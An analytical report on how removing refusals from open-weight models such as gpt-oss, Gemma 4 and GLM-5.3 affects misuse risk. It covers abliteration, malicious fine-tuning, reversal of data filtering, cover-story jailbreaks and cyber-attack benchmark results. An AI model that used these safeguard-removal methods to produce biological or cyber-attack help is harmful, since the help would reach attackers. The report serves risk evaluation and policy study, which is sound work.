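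Abliteration may affect gpt-oss differently from Gemma, because the Gemma models in these comparisons are dense and gpt-oss is a mixture of experts. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that their edits worked less well on mixture-of-experts models on average, and that refusal was spread widely across the internal blocks of the largest ones. Removing refusals from such a model might require changing more of it, with more risk of damage. DeepSeek-V3, the only model in their study that lost more than a point on MMLU, was a mixture of experts, but one case is weak evidence.

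It is also unclear how many public fine-tunes have added dangerous skills. The 10a Labs census found 178 training datasets alongside the uncensored models, but that number doesn't show whether the datasets' answers are correct or whether a model would learn anything new from them. Anyone who successfully trained a model in a harmful field might also keep it private.

To tell whether a fine-tune has gained skill or only lost its refusals, a tester could compare it with an abliterated copy of the same original model. Both would answer, but only the fine-tune could have learned something new. If it clearly outperformed the copy on unfamiliar tasks, and a check had found that abliteration hadn't damaged the copy, that would be good evidence of added skill.

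With gpt-oss, cybersecurity would be the easiest subject to test first. The original never refused OpenAI's hacking challenges, so if a fine-tune scored higher than the original, fewer refusals could not explain the difference.

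## Whether compliant answers give an attacker real help

A compliant answer to a harmful request helps an attacker only if it meets four conditions. It must be correct. It must be better than what the attacker could have found without the model. The attacker must be able to use it with the skill, time and equipment they have, so even perfect instructions for a laboratory procedure don't help someone without a laboratory. The answer must also get the attacker past an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped them.

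These conditions don't apply to content that is harmful in itself, such as a story that sexualises a child.

No common test covers all four conditions.

| Kind of test | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | Whether the model answers | All four conditions |
| Questions with known answers | Whether the model is correct | Whether the person needed the model or could use its answer |
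| Comparison with web searches | Whether the answer improves on other sources | Whether the person could use it |
| Trial with people in a laboratory | Whether people get further with the model than without it | Any obstacle the organisers removed, such as obtaining materials |
| Investigation of a real attack | Whether the attacker used a model | Often, whether the attack would have failed without it |

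OpenAI's biology tests mostly belong in the second row, and Tech Against Terrorism's pilot belongs in the third.

### Combining compliance with knowledge

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined the first two kinds of test in one number. They work at FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. They measured how often a model complied with harmful requests about biological weapons, and how accurately it answered the biology part of WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions. WMDP covers knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, but the questions themselves are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The researchers then multiplied the two results:

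effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the amount by which this product rises when someone removes the model's refusals.

The team tested five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They removed refusals by fine-tuning the models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and also used abliteration on all but the largest. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Removing refusals hardly changed accuracy, but accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest. The safety gap grew with size because removing refusals exposed more knowledge in the larger models.

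Effective dangerous capability stayed below 0.05 for four of the five original models, regardless of their size. A developer that tested only the released versions would have seen almost no sign that the larger models could be more dangerous.

At 95% compliance, multiplying compliance by accuracy would give about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that someone who knew no biology could score 46% on these questions by always choosing the longest answer. Most of the smallest model's score might therefore reflect test-taking tricks. If so, these figures overstate how dangerous the small models are and understate how much the danger grows with size.

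Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might know the harmless background in WMDP but be worse at answering dangerous questions, which would make the product too high. Recognising a correct option is also easier than writing a complete answer. The fine-tuned copies scored about as well as the originals on WMDP but typically 10 to 30 points lower on harmless open-ended trivia questions, a loss that abliteration did not cause.

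FAR.AI's team found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models but does not appear to have published results for Gemma or gpt-oss. The pattern probably extends to both families, since removing refusals can leave most of a model's general knowledge intact. Anyone who runs the test on a fine-tuned derivative will need to check its training data. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions in the training data for its own maliciously fine-tuned version, so a high WMDP score from that version would mean little.

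Accuracy matters as well as compliance. Suppose two refusal-removed models each answer 90 of 100 harmful requests, but 80% of the first model's answers are correct and 30% of the second's are. They would appear equally dangerous on a compliance test, although the first gives 72 correct answers and the second gives 27.

The difference is much larger for a project that needs ten correct answers in a row. If the errors are independent, the first model gets all ten right about 11% of the time, and the second about six times in a million. A user who can spot a mistake and ask again might succeed with either model, but one who can't will usually fail even with the first.

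### What happened when novices tried

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could use a model's answers in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone received safety training and four hours of practice with language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work.

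The five tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus). Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

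With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to finish. They calculated afterwards that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result is good evidence that the models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

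Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The group with language models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of that group completed the step. A statistical model fitted after the trial estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so access could also have made success less likely.

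The participants' chat logs help explain why good test scores didn't lead to finished experiments. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise such errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos can show physical techniques that are hard to describe in text.

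### What the trial implies for gpt-oss and Gemma

Participants could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several OpenAI models, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the final weeks. Neither Gemma nor gpt-oss was included, although gpt-oss came out during the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous requests, but they may still have had their trained refusals.

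The result is relevant to gpt-oss because o3 was in the trial, and even OpenAI's maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better than o3 at biology overall. A gpt-oss derivative would therefore probably have helped these novices no more than the trial's models did. It might have helped them less, since gpt-oss can't examine images and 60% of the participants with model access uploaded them. That disadvantage may be small, because participants who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

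The same reasoning doesn't apply to Gemma 4, which lacks such a comparison and came out more than seven months after the trial ended. Novices may also have become better at using language models since 2025.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants worked alone, had eight weeks, and had little experience, whereas a trained biologist can pick out the good answers from a model and use only those. But the trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, because it supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't require anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. So it didn't test whether a model would get someone past the bottleneck of setting up a laboratory without attracting attention.

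The trial also raises doubt about how much removing refusals would help an attacker in this field. The clearest benefit was in cell culture, a routine technique with many legitimate uses, so an unmodified model would probably explain it. Removing refusals would matter more for openly dangerous steps, which the trial deliberately left out.

### Filtering training data to leave less to expose

Because abliteration adds no knowledge, filtering hazardous material out of the training data should leave it less to expose.

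To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used a keyword list to find documents related to biological threats, and their strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training collection. The resulting models did no better than chance on questions about such threats when they couldn't compare the answer options. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

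The team also tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this much more than models protected by other methods. By comparison, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", which tries to suppress knowledge a model has already acquired, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*.

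The experiment used much weaker models than gpt-oss or Gemma 4. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model reached 50% on the full WMDP biology test, only four points better than always choosing the longest answer. They used harder versions of the test for their comparisons, so the effect of filtering is real, but it may differ in a model that learns more from each document and can infer missing facts.

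Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, so a search tool might restore much of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could read the passage directly, so the model would add little. This argument is persuasive when the person is an expert, but a novice might not understand the passage, and the model could explain it.

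They also tried adding circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material. This made the models worse at using hazardous passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied such a passage.

### How easily someone could undo the filtering

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the ten thousand training steps needed to reverse the protection described in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. They calculated this from the computing time that O'Brien and colleagues reported, without repeating the attack. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

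They did run such an attack on specialised models for protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had little effect on other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost at most about $80. The cost rose with model size, so larger models may cost more to restore, but $80 is far below the millions of dollars available to OpenAI's imagined attacker.

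Two experiments with language models used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the difference was about 30 times. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging, though gpt-oss is more than 60 times as large as their largest model.

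Rathi and Radford also found that models trained with medical text filtered out learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This bears on Kawin Ethayarajh's worry that filtered models would be too naive to recognise malicious use. But Rathi and Radford note that earlier studies of toxic language found the opposite, so the effect may depend on what the developer removes.

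*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that filtering alone could be very fragile. Its filtered billion-parameter model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of one book, to catch up with an unfiltered model at predicting such text. Training the model to predict medical text badly, at regular intervals throughout pre-training, raised that number about 20-fold, to 2.1 million. The filtered model's 100,000 tokens are a tiny fraction of the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the studies used different models and subjects, and predicting medical text is a different test from answering questions about biological threats.

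These results suggest that filtering would do more against abliteration than against fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards. They hardly need skill to get a model without refusals, because they can download a copy that someone else has altered. Good filtering would make that copy less useful. But if one capable person retrained the model on the missing material and published the result, everyone else could download that too.

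### Filtering in gpt-oss and Gemma

OpenAI's data filtering for gpt-oss seems to have achieved much less than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, since it caused no clear drop in biology scores. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this contrast that success may depend on the details of the filter. It adds that developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to find out which details matter.

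For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind reports "careful input data pre-processing and scrutiny" as a safety measure. That description is too general to show whether the company removed hazardous biology from the training data, or how much. Unless outsiders have those details or a test of a Gemma derivative's knowledge after its refusals are removed, they can't assume it has less knowledge of hazardous biology to expose.

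Casper and colleagues judge that filtering works best for removing knowledge of a whole scientific or engineering field, and less well for narrow scientific topics or simple behaviour such as offensive language. Cybersecurity is an even harder case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, so removing it would make the model worse at protecting software.

### Documented misuse

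The best-known attack software built on gpt-oss is PromptLock, which was a demonstration. In August 2025 the security company ESET reported it as ransomware that used the smaller gpt-oss model to write some of its code. Researchers at New York University then said it was their prototype. PromptLock used the ordinary gpt-oss, so it shows that someone can build such software without first removing the model's refusals. It doesn't show that a criminal has done so, or that the model made the software more effective than conventional ransomware.

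Evidence of real misuse is clearer for other open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues report that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These generators belong to neither the gpt-oss nor the Gemma family, but their use shows that people do alter and use open-weight models for criminal purposes. The harm is in the images themselves, so the four conditions don't apply.

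The record is much less clear for harms that depend on all four conditions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) states that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet occurred, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. Neither that article nor Tech Against Terrorism's count of AI-assisted attacks identifies a crime committed with a refusal-removed gpt-oss or Gemma. Such crimes may still have happened without being identified, because investigators often can't tell which model wrote a piece of malicious code or a fraudulent message.

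## Whether the worst-case tests still bound the risk

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss relies on its own tests to predict how dangerous other people could make the model. Its researchers used malicious fine-tuning (MFT) to make the model as dangerous as they could, and it stayed below the company's High threshold. Most outsiders have less money, weaker tools and less knowledge of the model, so their versions should stay below the threshold too. The derivatives that researchers have tested fit this prediction, since abliteration made them more willing to answer but no more capable. But most of those derivatives came from people who only wanted a model that doesn't refuse, so they are weak evidence about what a determined, well-funded group could produce.

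A test gives a measured score, and the model's true limit may be higher. The worst case stays below the threshold only if

measured score + ability the testers missed < threshold

Suppose the threshold is 60 points on some scale and the testers measure 45. They could have missed almost 15 points and the model would still be below the threshold. But if better software adds five points a year to what the same weights can do, the model will reach the threshold in three years even if the original measurement was perfect. Using the result to bound the risk also assumes that serious danger begins at roughly 60 points and that no outsider has more resources than the attacker the testers imagined.

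### How much ability OpenAI may have missed

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why their MFT versions may fall short of the worst case. Their training sets were small and had gaps. The cybersecurity set, for example, had many cryptography exercises but no real "zero-days", which are flaws that a program's maker doesn't yet know about. They gave the model only basic tools, although earlier research had improved results with software that tracks progress on a long task and divides the work among several copies of a model. They also didn't retrain gpt-oss on the hazardous biology data that OpenAI had filtered out. They think this could matter because many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge than on reasoning, and their method mainly trains reasoning.

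The tests' reliance on basic tools is a bigger concern in cybersecurity than in biology. Most of gpt-oss's failures on the hacking exercises came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Software that keeps a plan and hands out smaller tasks might compensate for some of these weaknesses. The one simple addition OpenAI tried made little difference, but more elaborate software might do better.

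The best outside check on this work is METR's review, published in October 2025. METR first saw results from o4-mini, on which OpenAI had tried out the method, along with transcripts and a description of the training data. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the reviewers' recommendations. METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as high-urgency.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
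|---|---|---|
| Drawing out more of the model's ability | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Further information | 3 | 1 |

OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI may have counted one high-urgency recommendation that METR lists as only partially addressed.

The review supports OpenAI on how well it drew out the model's ability, which matters most for the inference. OpenAI carried out all four of METR's high-urgency recommendations on this, including training on material closer to the laboratory-protocol test where gpt-oss was weakest. It did much less to widen the range of tests, so a dangerous skill outside that range could have gone unnoticed.

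OpenAI kept the review narrow. It accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, and it didn't ask METR whether to release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review and approve the published text. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. The reference concerned how OpenAI had responded to a request for clear criteria for the High threshold.

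### A threshold that outsiders can't check

METR asked OpenAI which scores would lead it to rate a model High, and why. This is the one request METR counts as only partially addressed. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, likely attackers and available safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds it had set before seeing the results. It didn't disclose the thresholds, its reasons for choosing them, or how it had registered them.

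Fixing a threshold in advance is good practice because it stops a company from raising it after a bad result. But outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that it did so. They also can't calculate the margin in the inequality above, because they know the measured scores but not the threshold.

The margin in biology may have been thin. METR describes o3, the closed model OpenAI used for comparison, as close to the High threshold. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, in which models look for errors in laboratory protocols. METR therefore thought ProtocolQA might largely decide whether OpenAI classed a model as High. An earlier version of that test had also overestimated models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. Results on the later TroubleshootingBench are somewhat reassuring, since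 o3 and the MFT gpt-oss both scored below the experts on that too.

OpenAI reports that the worst-case gpt-oss was roughly level with o3 in biology, which puts it just below the High threshold. Underestimating its biology capability by a few points could therefore matter. A similar error would matter much less in cybersecurity, where OpenAI judged even its best models to be well below High.

### The well-funded company

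OpenAI assumed an attacker with a bigger budget than almost anyone who publishes an uncensored model. But METR points out that this scenario leaves out organisations with more resources than that attacker, such as a biology start-up that does major retraining on gpt-oss for its own purposes and then releases the weights for others to build on.

The start-up wouldn't need to intend any harm. It might train the model on good laboratory data to make it a better research assistant, and so improve the troubleshooting skills that gpt-oss lacked. If it published the result, a hobbyist without the resources of OpenAI's attacker could remove the refusals in an afternoon. The resulting model could be more dangerous than the one OpenAI tested. Wallace and colleagues recognise that harmless scientific training can produce dangerous skills as a by-product, but their budget limit excludes the largest training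 runs of this kind.

A recent Chinese release shows how much a model can gain from further training. Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Xu's *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3* reports that it has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and improved because of much more post-training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai rewarded the model for finding security flaws, and that its ability to exploit them then rose more than the company had intended. Its score more than doubled on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

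By contrast, when OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking challenges, its score barely changed. The two results are compatible, because Z.ai was improving its own model, probably with a much larger budget, and gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. But GLM-5.3 shows that a small gain from a modest amount of extra training is poor evidence of what a large amount would do. It also shows that a developer can give a model offensive skills without aiming to.

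### What newer tools could add

Published weights stay the same, but the software around them improves and computing gets cheaper. Casper and colleagues note that small additions, such as a few training examples or more rounds of reasoning, have raised some models significantly above their advertised ability. They add that researchers don't yet understand this hidden potential well in open-weight models.

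Falling prices make repeated attempts more practical. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that a simulated attack in which a model processes 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, at the developers' list prices. At DeepSeek's price, the 367 attempts that Wallace and colleagues estimated for gpt-oss on the professional hacking challenges would cost about $437 in total if each used that many tokens. This is only a rough guide because the models and tasks differ. Still, money is no longer much of an obstacle for an attacker working on a private copy of some software.

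More computing power doesn't always help, though. In the same tests, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger closed model for the first 11 steps of the attack and then stalled. UK AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. Better software might fix a planning problem but probably not a lack of security skill.

OpenAI's published results describe what gpt-oss could do with the tools of August 2025. Outsiders can't retest the worst-case versions with newer tools, because OpenAI kept those weights private. To get an up-to-date figure for biology, they would have to repeat the training first, and OpenAI described it only in general terms. It had good reason to, since a full recipe would help the people it was worried about.

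A partial re-test in cybersecurity would be much easier and wouldn't require training a dangerous model. The ordinary gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking exercises, and many of them come from public competitions. A researcher could run it on those public exercises with current agent software and compare the scores with OpenAI's. A large rise would show that the 2025 result is no longer an upper limit.

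Gemma 4 is harder to assess because no worst-case test result for it has been published. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Gemma 4 came out the following month with a large gain in ability, and Google's published safety results don't show whether Google also strengthened its testing.

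### Stronger models that anyone can download

The upper limit for gpt-oss has become less certain, and other developers have published open-weight models that are much better at hacking than gpt-oss. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. UK AISI estimated that the best open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, and thinks its methods slightly underestimate the open models.

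The next model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 32% on ExploitBench in a joint evaluation in July 2026, against 24% for GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It didn't produce a complete attack in any of the benchmark's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. It did better in a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

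The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so one success in ten doesn't mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company. The result is still a large change from August 2025, when OpenAI's best efforts with gpt-oss had no success on networks that OpenAI rated easy or medium. The testers didn't fine-tune or edit Kimi K3, and they had no refusals to remove because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

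In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had withheld from general release because of the model's hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the figures. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack from a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. On a separate test that required taking control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed them all.

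Other testers give GLM-5.3 much higher scores on the same browser benchmark, as Baptista and Chen report for Z.ai and Vonk for CAISI.

| Tester | How it counted | GLM-5.3 | Closed model used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete attacks, as a share of all attempts | 12% | 14% (Mythos Preview) |
| Z.ai | The company's own figures | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| CAISI | Best of three attempts, with credit for partial success | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |

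GLM-5.3 looks almost equal to a leading closed model by Anthropic's count but well behind by CAISI's, partly because CAISI compared it with newer models. CAISI puts the overall lag at about four months. A danger threshold has to specify how testers should count, because a limit of 50% on this benchmark would pass GLM-5.3 under Anthropic's method and fail it under the other two.

The unmodified GLM-5.3 refuses more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. According to Vonk, Anthropic abliterated it for about $4,400 in computing and estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The edited model refused between 2% and 12% of such requests and did no worse on science questions. When the researchers asked it to carry out attacks in a simulated world, it complied every time. A simple cover story worked on the unedited model 64% of the time. Other people had put modified versions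 online within days of the release.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and doesn't publish its own weights, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, as Vonk points out. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the case for banning open models is weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. This is a fair reply to predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. It also doesn't challenge Anthropic's measurements, and CAISI, which has no model to sell, calls GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

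### How stronger models change the argument

These releases mostly lower the marginal risk of gpt-oss and Gemma derivatives. Someone who wants to attack software can choose GLM-5.3, edited or not, and has little reason to prefer a weaker model. Criminals seem to be aware of this, since Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who says hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them.

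This reasoning has two limits. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, so Gemma 4 with its refusals removed may still add something for someone who wants to work offline on an ordinary computer. The comparisons also cover only cybersecurity, so they don't show that the newer models have overtaken gpt-oss or Gemma 4 in hazardous biology, where the margin was thinner to begin with. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other subjects.

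OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss is much harder to repeat for the stronger models. OpenAI could make large errors in its cybersecurity tests and still be right, because gpt-oss failed the hardest ones completely. A developer whose unmodified model sometimes completes a 32-step attack has far less room for error. Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's refusals but didn't train it further for hacking, so its worst-case capability is at least as high as their published figures.

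Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks after the launch to finish its safety evaluation and strengthen the model, according to Vonk. Any refusals it added in that time could protect only against people who don't edit the weights. Under OpenAI's approach, Z.ai would have to show that GLM-5.3 is below a danger threshold with its refusals removed. That would be difficult, because GLM-5.3 is about as good at these tasks as a model that a rival considered too dangerous for general release.

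A developer in this position might argue that its model adds little marginal risk beyond what people can already download. The summer of 2026 shows how that argument can fail, because each release raised the baseline for judging the next. Kimi K3 scored eight points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, an increase that its developer could have called modest. A month later, GLM-5.3 scored 54% or 61%, depending on the tester, which was 22 to 29 points above Kimi K3 and 30 to 37 points above GLM-5.2. The best open-weight score had more than doubled between mid-June and the end of August, although the testers may not have scored all three models in the same way.

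A limit on how much each release may add wouldn't stop this climb, because the additions accumulate over successive releases. A developer could also meet the limit by waiting, since a model that would have been a large advance in June could be a negligible one in September with the same absolute capability.

Low marginal risk can still be a good reason not to worry about a particular weak model. Withholding gpt-oss today would hardly hinder a hacker who can rent the hardware to run GLM-5.3. But low marginal risk can't justify a whole series of releases, which is why Wallace and colleagues want developers to judge absolute risk as well. They think even small open-weight models could reach the High threshold if progress continues at a similar pace. If that happened, the test they designed would no longer support a release, however well the developer carried it out.

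### What experts want developers to test

Testing a model after deliberate harmful retraining has become a mainstream recommendation. In July 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from AI companies and government safety institutes, listed it as a research priority for open-weight models and said developers should do it before release. They also recommended careful filtering of training data, which they consider the hardest safeguard to remove currently, and better ways of tracing harmful derivatives to their origin.

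Casper and colleagues find no standard procedure for worst-case tests. Most research covers only fine-tuning, although people can also merge models, compress them or train one on another's answers, and a model that withstands one kind of change may not withstand another. Testing every combination would take too many resources, so they want research into which attacks developers need to try and which are redundant. Without common tests, they warn, developers may miss dangerous capabilities or add superficial safeguards that happen to do well on the few tests they run.

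METR proposes that developers ideally publish the test scores that would count as dangerous and keep them fixed from one model to the next. Because new benchmarks keep appearing, METR would also accept regular updates, provided the developer shares them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. This would cost little compared with training a model, and it would let outsiders see how close a result came to the danger threshold.

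Better tests before release can't anticipate every later tool, so the results will need updating for as long as people use the weights. If a re-test of gpt-oss or Gemma 4 found a dangerous capability, the developer couldn't recall the model, but it could warn the people who would have to defend against it. UK AISI similarly treats the four to seven months before open models catch up with closed ones as time for defenders to find and fix flaws with the best closed systems, before attackers have anything comparable.
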